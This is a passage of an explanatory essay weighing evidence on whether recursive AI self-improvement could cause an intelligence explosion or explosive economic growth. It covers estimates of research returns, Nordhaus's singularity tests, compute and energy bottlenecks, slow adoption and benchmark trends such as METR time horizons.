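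Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth doesn't speed up, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Another of Harris's readers answered that AI developers can often get around a shortage. If they run short of data, they can use computing power to generate more, or look for algorithms that learn from less. This is a good reply about inputs that can replace one another, but not about steps that developers can't skip, such as waiting for a model to finish training.

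Physical constraints come fourth. Thorstad's example is Moore's law, where heat and the cost of factories are already slowing progress. These constraints count against an intelligence explosion that needs ever better chips, but much less against one in which AI improves only its own software and runs on existing computers.

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten made the same point in a series of blog posts in 2018. Computers had become exponentially faster for decades, but the ratings of the best chess programs had risen in a straight line. Thorstad cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found the same pattern in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. He adds that if intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have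 become 33 million times as intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

How serious this is depends on the scale used to measure progress. Suppose every doubling of computing power adds 70 points to a program's Elo rating. With 1,024 times as much power, the program gains 700 points. Because Elo is logarithmic, that lead means odds of about 56 to 1 in its favor against the earlier version. The returns are still less than proportional, since the odds grow 56-fold while computing power grows 1,024-fold, but they are much better than "linear" suggests. Neither the rating nor the odds measthe how much better a system has become at AI research, which is what an intelligence explosion depends on.

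The most important reply in the comments is that growth can be hyperbolic even when ideas get much harder to find. It cites a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who argue that this could happen if AI can do most work and people can turn extra output into more AI workers. A commenter defending Thorstad answered that he treats diminishing returns not as a decisive obstacle but as one reason for doubt, which it would take a strong argument to overcome. Both sides agree that returns diminish, but they disagree about whether returns diminish too fast for hyperbolic growth.

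Bostrom's defence of the intelligence explosion also depends on whether research gets harder. He takes the rate at which AI improves to be the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it, and expects the effort to be high and the difficulty low. Part of his case was that a roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. Thorstad correctly replies that the effort had grown 18-fold, though this weakens Bostrom's case less than it seems to.

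### What it takes to keep accelerating

Whether growth keeps accelerating depends on $r$, the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of the total research done on it. In the earlier case, AI does all the research on its own software, using a fixed stock of computers. At the starting speed, doubling the total research would take twelve months. The table shows three doublings, with $r = 0.7$ and with $r = 1.4$.

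| Total research | Software level at r = 0.7 | Months for this doubling | Software level at r = 1.4 | Months for this doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 2 | 1.6 | 9.2 | 2.6 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 11.4 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 4.3 | 14.0 | 18.4 | 4.2 |

The first doubling takes less than twelve months in both cases, because the software keeps improving. With $r = 0.7$, each later doubling takes 23 per cent longer than the one before, and the acceleration fades. With $r = 1.4$, each takes 24 per cent less time, and infinitely many would fit into 30 months. The threshold between these two outcomes is $r = 1$, as in the growth equations.

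Whichever $r$ we choose, ideas get harder to find by the same amount, with research productivity, as Bloom and his colleagues define it, falling to an eighth of its starting value. The cases differ in how much the technology has improved meanwhile, and therefore in how much extra research it can do. So a fall in research productivity doesn't by itself show that an explosion would fizzle out.

Under Moore's law, the density of chips doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the number of researchers doubled only a little more than four times, which puts $r$ at around 5. If chips had been able to do the chip makers' research, the 18-fold rise in effort that Thorstad cites would not have stopped growth from accelerating. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' estimates put $r$ at only about a third. Because $r$ varies so widely, an argument about AI needs a figure for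 AI.

### Estimates for AI software

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual way to estimate $r$. Researchers compare how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown. If algorithms improved faster, $r$ is above 1.

Several groups tried this in 2024 and 2025. At Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, Ege Erdil and colleagues used computer chess, where volunteers publicly test changes to the leading open-source program. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, also writing for Epoch AI, used image recognition and language models. At Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared doubling times in several areas of software with the growth of research inputs. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then made another estimate based on image recognition.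 Tadepalli (2026) collected these results and added one of his own in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

| Estimate | Data | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several areas of software | None | 1–4 |
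| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli (2026) | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, which is mildly encouraging for supporters of an intelligence explosion. But the six measurements are not independent, since some rely on the same technology or the same records of staff numbers. The highest central value comes from language models, which matter most, and the only one below 1 comes from chess, which has good data but resembles modern AI research least.

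By contrast, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) multiplies together the strength of each link in the feedback loop and concludes from this rough calculation that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. In its model, AI can also improve at benchmarks of AI research without improving at the wider range of economically important work, in which case the benchmarks would exaggerate the effect.

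The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, according to Noahpinion. They conclude from an economic model of self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. This is evidence against constant returns, but rising costs are compatible with values of $r$ on either side of 1, as the earlier example with two values showed.

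All these estimates come mostly from research by people, but a million copies of one AI model might work together less well than a million people with different ideas. Naam reviews experiments with many agents working in parallel in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* He finds that extra agents help solve many problems quickly, but the gains on harder problems shrink very fast and may stop. Models that predict an explosion assume much larger gains. If doubling the number of agents helped only half as much as doubling the number of researchers has in the past, an $r$ of 1.4 would become 0.7.

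Naam admits that there are fewer experiments than he would like. His results would also matter less if AI research consisted mainly of small, separate improvements that agents could divide among themselves. Patel thinks it does, and he expects AI to make rapid progress by combining great persistence with ideas from many fields, as it has in mathematics.

### More researchers or better ones

Using a single value of $r$ assumes that many weak researchers are equivalent to a few excellent ones. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore distinguishes AI's capability (the share of research tasks it can do) from its efficiency (how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power).

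In his model an intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If AI becomes more efficient but can't take on new tasks, the tasks that only people can do hold everything up. If it can do more and more tasks but becomes no more efficient, the same computers have to spread their work over a longer list, as if a company kept opening departments without hiring anyone. Each kind of progress has its own return:

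$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R}, \qquad r_C = \frac{g_\alpha}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}.$$

Here $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort, $g_\nu$ is the growth rate of efficiency, and $g_\alpha$ is the rate at which the share of human-only tasks shrinks. The number $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, measures how easily progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another. Growth keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1.

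Tadepalli estimates that software efficiency grows by 0.92 a year and research staff by 0.86, both measured in natural logarithms, so each year software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient while the staff grows to 2.4 times its size. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an efficiency return of 1.07. This is only slightly above the level needed for an explosion in the model, and lowering it by about 6 per cent would prevent one.

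Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so he estimates capability from METR's time horizon. He assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and that tasks become rarer in a regular way as they get longer. On these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that people still have to do. After removing the part of the trend that came from larger computers, he gets a capability return of 3.45.

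That number is less secure than it looks. Tadepalli uses just 15 tasks, which took people between four and 18.5 hours, to estimate how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. If he includes tasks of more than one hour, the capability return falls to about 1.4. Nobody has measured $\sigma$, so he takes a value of 0.61 from a model of the wider economy. Setting $\sigma$ to zero, the lowest value he considers, also lowers the return to about 1.4, and making both changes lowers it to 0.54.

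Tadepalli allowed for such uncertainty by drawing 200,000 combinations of plausible values. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of them. In 37 per cent only capability improved fast enough, in 7 per cent only efficiency did, and in 7 per cent neither did. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. His model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which could be a separate limit. But he treats AI with better judgement than any human researcher as merely more efficient, so he may be underestimating what it could do.

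His firmer result is that efficiency is more likely than capability to be the obstacle. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the combinations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 24 per cent for everything else combined. An explosion occurred in none of the combinations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

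### Why the estimates fall on both sides of 1

Researchers disagree about both numbers in the ratio. Tadepalli's efficiency figure is a weighted average of four measurements. The next table shows the return each measurement would give by itself, first with research effort defined as staff alone, then with the computing power for experiments included, which has grown faster than staff.

| How researchers measured efficiency | Improvement a year | Return, counting staff | Return, counting staff and experiments |
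|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running models that reach a fixed score on science questions, after allowing for better hardware | 3.2 times | 1.36 | 1.02 |
| Computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard | 2.7 times | 1.15 | 0.86 |
| Computing power needed to train an image recognizer to a fixed standard | 2.5 times | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| Gains in language models that don't depend on the size of the model | 1.1 times | 0.10 | 0.08 |

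Changing only what counts as research moves two of the four returns from above 1 to below it. The very low figures in the last row come from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of language model with and without later innovations. They attributed all but a factor of 2.6 of the almost 7,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 to changes that help large models more than small ones. If they are right, much of the apparent progress in software depended on companies also building bigger models, and it might not continue on a fixed stock of computers.

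Tadepalli's preferred measure of efficiency also covers a different period, April 2024 to November 2025, from his staff numbers, which start in late 2022. Because staff, computing power and the use of AI all grew together, nobody can tell from the totals how much progress an extra researcher would have produced. Even a correct value of $r$ for the past few years would be a local measurement, like Chalmers's example of Turing, and $r$ could fall below 1 once AI had found the easier improvements.

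AI companies could settle some of this by publishing each year how much computing power their best models need for a fixed set of tasks, along with staff numbers and experiment budgets for the same dates. Wu lists measurements that companies could reasonably share. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate needs experiments, and a simple one would give similar teams different amounts of AI help or computing power for a few months and compare how much each team improves the same software. Anthropic has sorted its research on models into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has published only the totals, so Tadepalli had to estimate capability from METR's tasks.

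## Economic limits: compute, slow sectors and adoption

Even if AI can keep improving its own software, the economy might not speed up with it. People also want food, houses and medical care, and AI companies need chips and electricity. The effect of one fast-improving input on economic growth depends mostly on how easily it can replace the inputs that improve slowly.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, searched US economic data for signs of an approaching singularity, by which he means output growth of more than 20 per cent a year. He points out that cheaper computing doesn't have to produce such growth, because people can't eat electronic output and every product takes some labour, energy and materials.

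The key number in his model is the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how readily buyers switch to an input when it becomes cheaper. If the price of computing halves relative to wages and $\sigma$ is 1.25, firms use 2.4 times as much computing per worker, so their spending on it rises by 19 per cent relative to wages. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, they use only 1.4 times as much and their relative spending falls by 29 per cent. Rapid improvement in computing therefore drives overall growth if $\sigma$ is above 1, because computing gradually comes to make up nearly all of the economy's costs, but eventually adds almost nothing to growth if $\sigma$ is below 1.

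In the first case, output ends up growing at roughly

$$h + s\,\frac{Y}{K},$$

where $h$ is the yearly improvement in information technology, $s$ is the share of output that people invest, and $Y/K$ is output per unit of capital. Since $Y/K$ itself grows at the rate $h$, the growth rate rises exponentially. That makes output a double exponential, the curve Kurzweil preferred, with no vertical asymptote. It can also take a long time to get going. In Nordhaus's simulation, technology improves by 10 per cent a year, the number of workers stays constant and $\sigma$ is 1.25, and growth takes about 70 years to become explosive. Wages explode too, although workers' share of income shrinks towards nothing.

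Nordhaus derived six tests from this model. The last column shows when recent trends, if they continue, would reach the point where growth passes 20 per cent a year in his simulation.

| Expected before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Projected date |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily ($\sigma$ above 1) | Unclear, because $\sigma$ is close to 1 | – |
| Productivity growth rises | No, it peaked in the 1950s | – |
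| Capital gets a rising share of income | Yes, by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | – |
| Information makes up a rising share of capital | Yes, but slowly | More than a century away |
| Productivity surges in industries that use computers | No | – |

The last test addresses the claim that official statistics miss most of the improvement in digital technology. If airlines and banks were buying much better computers than the statistics record, the unrecorded improvement would appear as unexplained growth in their productivity. Nordhaus found no broad sign of such growth.

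He also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the fastest-improving goods, which would raise average growth. In data going back to 1929, they had shifted it slightly away from those goods, which slowed growth by around 0.1 percentage points a year.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity is not near. A commenter in a forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, objected that Nordhaus had relied on a small amount of short-term data and a rather opinionated model. The projected dates also come from extending a straight line through quantities that should speed up if the hypothesis is right, so they would put a real singularity too late. The tests are more useful for checking whether a take-off has started than for predicting its date.

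### The same series in 2026

American labour productivity outside farming has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But growth slowed from 3.2 per cent in 2024 to 2.3 per cent in 2025, according to revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, and to 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The average since 2019 is a little below the 2.36 per cent that Gordon found for the eight decades before 1972.

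The 3.6 per cent in The Tribune's headline is one quarter's growth converted to a yearly rate, and such figures vary a lot from quarter to quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gave 4.9 per cent for the third quarter of 2025, although productivity had risen by only 1.9 per cent over the whole year.

The test on capital's share of income looks more favourable to the singularity hypothesis. Workers received 53.8 per cent of output in late 2025, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) called the lowest level in the series. By the third quarter of 2026 their share had fallen to 53.0 per cent. The remaining 47 per cent is still below Nordhaus's threshold of 80 per cent for capital. At the pace he measured, capital's share would reach that threshold in about 70 years, which hardly changes his date of 2100. At the pace of those three quarters it would take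 about 31 years, but three quarters are too few to establish a trend, and statisticians often revise these figures.

A falling labour share also doesn't have to come from AI. It had been falling since about 2000, and Nordhaus said that economists didn't fully understand why. Real hourly pay rose by 1.0 per cent over the latest year, whereas wages in his simulation accelerate along with output.

### What slow tasks do to fast ones

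In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones make a general argument that rapid progress in some tasks may not speed up the whole economy. They treat production as many tasks that can't easily replace one another, with machines taking over more of them each year. As the automated tasks get cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their money on them.

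Farming went through this long ago. About two-fifths of American workers had farm jobs in 1900 and fewer than one in fifty do now, because each farmer produces so much more. Another doubling of farm productivity would therefore add little to total output. Growth comes to depend on work that is essential and hard to improve, such as nursing or building. In the three economists' model, automation can continue forever without raising the growth rate, because each newly automated task only makes up for the shrinking importance of those automated earlier.

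Thorstad's figure of a tenfold limit comes from the simplest version of this argument. If a fraction $f$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

If a machine can do nine hours of a ten-hour job, the job still takes one hour even when the machine is infinitely fast. People can therefore finish at most ten jobs in the time one used to take.

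| Share of the work that speeds up | That share becomes 10 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99 per cent | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9 per cent | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

In the top row, making the machine infinitely fast instead of 1,000 times as fast gains almost nothing, whereas automating half of the remaining hour would double the limit.

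Believers in rapid growth reply that AI will keep automating tasks until little or nothing is left for people. Nordhaus gives the example of a cockpit, where going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while going from one to none raises it without limit. But in a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, innovation keeps creating new tasks that people do better than machines. The slow share of the economy then lasts as long as new tasks appear faster than AI learns to do them. Nordhaus doubts that new tasks would appear fast enough if machines became superintelligent and took over the work of automating tasks.

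Another reply is that a tenfold increase would be enormous, and the slow-task argument limits how far output can rise but not how quickly. If world output rose tenfold in ten years, it would grow by 26 per cent a year, which is a singularity by Nordhaus's definition. Over a century, the same increase would require growth of only 2.3 per cent a year, which few people would notice as a break.

Even the limit of ten depends on an assumption about substitution. Suppose the fast inputs make up 90 per cent of costs at the start and then become unlimited, while the slow input stays fixed. For $\sigma$ below 1, output can rise by at most a factor of

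$$10^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

This limit is 10 if $\sigma$ is 0.5, but only 2.2 if it is 0.25, and 10,000 if it is 0.8. At 1 or above there is no limit. So the most important test is the one on which Nordhaus's data were unclear, with $\sigma$ somewhere near 1. An economy with a $\sigma$ of 0.8 could go through a huge break with the past before slow tasks held it back.

### The arguments for explosive growth

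Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as growth in gross world product of more than 30 per cent a year, enough to double it every two years and eight months. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed arguments about whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution, and found three main reasons to think it could.

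One argument, made by Alexander, is that AI workers would restore the feedback loop that once operated through population growth. If the numbers of workers and machines both double, output should roughly double even without new ideas. If the extra workers also have ideas that make everyone 10 per cent more productive, output rises 2.2-fold, and the surplus pays for a larger expansion next time.

The number of AI workers could also grow very quickly. If the equipment to run one costs $50,000, each earns $50,000 a year after expenses, and the owners reinvest half of those earnings, the AI workforce grows by 50 per cent a year. Finally, automating most jobs within a few years would produce one huge jump in output, even if growth did not accelerate afterwards.

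Erdil and Besiroglu then examined nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and the possibility of slow automation. They judged most of these unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. They were least sure about how strictly governments would regulate AI and how much physical bottlenecks would slow production.

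The whole case depends on AI that can replace people in entire jobs, as the hypothetical AI worker does. As long as machines can do only parts of jobs, the slow-task argument still mostly holds.

### Can researchers stand in for computers?

The need for computing power, or compute, also slows AI research, because researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a great deal of it. According to an estimate cited by Wu, OpenAI used a tenth of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If AI supplied a million extra researchers but no extra chips, they would have to share the compute already available for experiments.

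In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily researchers can replace compute, measured by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of the two from 2014 to 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Their basic model put $\sigma$ at 2.58, which implies that large numbers of AI researchers could keep speeding up research on a fixed stock of chips. Their other model measured compute by how many experiments it could run at the scale of the best current models. It put $\sigma$ at about zero, which implies that extra researchers would add nothing without extra compute.

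The results differ because the models grew so fast. A company with ten times as much compute can run ten times as many experiments of a fixed size, but no more than before if each experiment is also ten times as large. Which count is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and the data don't show whether they can. Wu and colleagues now describe the findings as inconclusive.

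Tom Davidson of Forethought had answered the compute objection earlier in 2025. He argued that better researchers would choose experiments more cleverly, make them smaller and stop failing ones early, and that more efficient algorithms would let the same chips run more experiments. He added that algorithms had continued to improve even though the number of experiments companies could run at the largest scale had not kept up with their spending. He expected compute to become a serious limit only late in an intelligence explosion, if at all.

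His last point is only moderate evidence against a $\sigma$ of zero, because companies were also running many more small experiments and hiring many more people in those years. Research could also speed up a lot without a very high $\sigma$. If researchers and compute each account for half of costs, unlimited researchers could make research at most twice as fast with a $\sigma$ of 0.5, 16 times as fast with 0.8, and 512 times as fast with 0.9.

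Compute could still limit the results of research even if it doesn't limit the research itself. Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithms help only large models. Wu and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms raise a model's capability only until their quality matches the compute used to train it. If training compute stays at 10 units, improving the algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but improving them from 10 to 1,000 does nothing.

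### How strong the feedback loop is

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Wu wrote with Tom Cunningham of METR and seven other economists, asks when AI progress would speed up without any growth in staff, chips or data. The authors call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their simplest calculation, it happens if the product of three numbers is above 1:

- the return to research, $r$, which they put at about 1
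- the gain in research effort from a slightly more capable AI
- the gain in capability from more efficient algorithms, which they put at 6.5.

The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. The middle number, which is the proportional gain in research productivity from each extra point on the index, then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make research at least 15 per cent or so more productive.

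The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a Claude model from February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that a more recent model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, and the authors think even this is probably too high. To reach the threshold, the staff would have needed to become about nine times as productive.

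This is only slightly reassuring, because estimates of $r$ for AI software vary widely. With Ho and Whitfill's figure of 1.89 for language models, the threshold falls to about 8 per cent, and the 9 per cent gain would just pass it. If AI had only doubled productivity, the gain would be about 4 per cent per point, which is below the threshold with either value of $r$. The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and the authors think the gain per point has been rising. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

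Their richer models show how acceleration could start and then stop. Suppose training a model requires two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress speeds up until the other process takes nearly all the time, as in the ten-hour job. Some improvements are also limited in size. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as efficient. They call the result a growth spurt, which would be a break in the trend, though perhaps a brief one.

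More capable AI also earns more money, which companies can spend on chips and data to improve it further. This feedback loop is slower than one based on software improvements, but it could remove the compute bottleneck that might otherwise end a spurt of AI progress.

### Chips, electricity and money

Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. But chip makers depend on a few suppliers that can't expand at that rate. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips, and it sold just 44 of them in 2024.

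Electricity will probably slow this growth before 2030. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and would use about 945 in 2030. If AI accounted for a tenth of the 2024 figure and takes all of the increase, its electricity use will rise about 14-fold. With chips becoming more efficient at the pace Koomey measured, that would support roughly 65 times as much computing. Doubling every seven months for six years would require more than 1,200 times as much. Either the agency's forecast is much too low, or the growth of computing must slow considerably.

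Money would run out soon afterwards. The computing that a dollar buys has been doubling about every two and a half years, so using 3.3 times as much computing each year means spending about 2.5 times as much each year. A company or industry spending $500 billion a year would have to spend more than $120 trillion a year six years later, about the world's annual output. According to Wu and colleagues, AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, fast enough to keep pace for a while, but investors who expect much larger profits later still fund most of the companies' spending.

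Residents can also stop construction. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and the projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. These cancellations are a small part of the industry's spending, and developers can often build elsewhere.

None of these limits prevents an intelligence explosion that runs on existing computers, but they make it unlikely that buying more chips can remain the main source of AI progress for many more years. If growth in chip purchases slows and software doesn't make up the difference, AI progress will slow too.

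### From invention to everyday use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think social limits matter more than the others. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did. Researchers first have to invent a method. Then companies have to turn it into reliable products, customers have to start using them, and organizations have to change how they work to get the full benefit. Faster invention does little to speed up the later steps.

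Electric motors are their main historical example. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with one big motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own small motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which took nearly forty years. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, careful testing adds further delay, and for good reason. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When independent researchers tested it at one hospital system, it missed about two-thirds of the cases.

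Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between how many people use AI and how much they use it. One study they cite found that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it assisted with at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Evidence from 2026 shows the same pattern among firms. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives in four countries and found that around 70 per cent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Wu and colleagues report that about nine in ten said it had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or less than half a per cent a year. Executives may not be good at predicting what future models can do, but the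 gains they report and expect are far smaller than economic growth of 20 per cent a year would require.

Some of the benefit doesn't appear in firms' figures. Another 2026 study asked people how much money they would want to give up chatbots, and estimated that consumers gain substantially more from chatbots than AI companies earn.

The most serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that an intelligence explosion could skip most of their steps. AI companies invent the methods, build the tools and use them in their own research, often within weeks. Their engineers are keen to use AI and can test a new training method without the approvals a hospital would require. Recursive self-improvement could therefore go a long way while the rest of the economy was still learning to use earlier chatbots. A much more capable AI might then need less adjustment from its users. Firms had to rebuild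 their factories to get the most from electric motors, but an AI that could join a video call and do a whole job would fit into a company much as a new employee does.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even AI researchers need feedback from real use, because a model that does well on tests may fail with customers. That is a good reason to expect slow progress in medicine or law, where feedback takes months or years, but a weaker one in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check many answers in seconds. Slow adoption is therefore good evidence against an economic singularity in the next few years, but little evidence of how fast AI is improving inside the companies that make it.

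## Benchmark trends in AI since 2019

Researchers measure how fast AI improves by giving each new model the same tests, called benchmarks, and plotting the scores against release dates. The longest series starts in 2019 with OpenAI's GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph. The main curves have risen since then and steepened in 2024. But a curve's shape depends partly on how the test converts ability into a score, so a plateau or sudden jump may come from the test rather than from a change in AI's abilities.

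### Scores that stop at 100 per cent

For years the standard test for language models was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to computer science. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-2 scored 32.4 per cent, when random guessing would give 25. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 by 2023, and GPT-4.1 got 90.2 in 2025. Companies have since stopped reporting the score. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 per cent. The scores trace an S-curve that flattens because of this limit in the test, and AI continued to improve after reaching it.

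The bottom of such a curve is misleading too. Exam designers often assume that a candidate's chance of answering a question correctly is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the candidate's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ measures how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. Suppose every question has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and a series of AI models gains exactly 1 point of ability every three months.

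| Month | Ability | Score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | −4 | 1.8 |
| 6 | −3 | 4.7 |
| 9 | −2 | 11.9 |
| 12 | −1 | 26.9 |
| 15 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 18 | 1 | 73.1 |
| 21 | 2 | 88.1 |
| 24 | 3 | 95.3 |

The score rises by 4 points in the first six months and by 68 in the next twelve. Anyone who saw only the scores would report a breakthrough followed by a plateau, although ability grows at the same pace throughout.

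Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts in more than 100 fields, had a similar start. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that the best systems answered about 5 per cent correctly at the beginning of 2025 and about 25 per cent by that autumn. This fivefold rise could come from steady improvement, since going from 5 to 25 per cent in the table takes less than two of the steady steps. Real exams mix easy and hard questions, which stretches the curve, but scores near zero still hide early progress. The scores therefore can't show whether the underlying gain in 2025 was smooth or sudden.

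### Two longer scales

To measure a trend over many years, researchers need a scale that still works after models reach the top score on each test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this by using harder tests as models master the easier ones. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90 per cent faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. The pace has changed little since then, as the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives a more recent Epoch AI figure of 14 points a year since late 2024.

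METR measures an AI model's time horizon in human working time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts every software task about eight times. METR then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50 per cent success |
|---|---|---|
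| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

Lee gives the first five figures. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the last, summarizing a report in The Information on a November 2026 METR update.

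The doubling time depends on where the trend begins. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg gives METR's figures as about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated 89 days for models released since 2024, and Faisal reports about 3.6 months (110 days) from the November update. The 188-day figure includes the recent fast years, so the pace before 2023 must have been slower. According to a forecaster's post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, extending the 2019–2025 trend would have given a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. AI had reached about twice that by November.

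### Eight curves and a blind test

A faster recent pace could be a single break between two steady trends or part of a continuous acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tries to distinguish these possibilities by fitting eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, which asks models to write code for unusual machine-learning problems. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon means exponential growth, and every other curve means growth that is faster or less regular.

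| Curve fitted | What it means for the time horizon |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Exponential growth |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Exponential growth with a jump and a new rate |
| A line that may bend once | Exponential growth whose rate may change |
| A line plus a term in $t\ln t$ | Slightly faster than exponential |
| Quadratic | Growth like $e^{t^2}$ |
| Power law | Growth like $e^{t^p}$, with $p$ above 1 |
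| Exponential | Double exponential growth |
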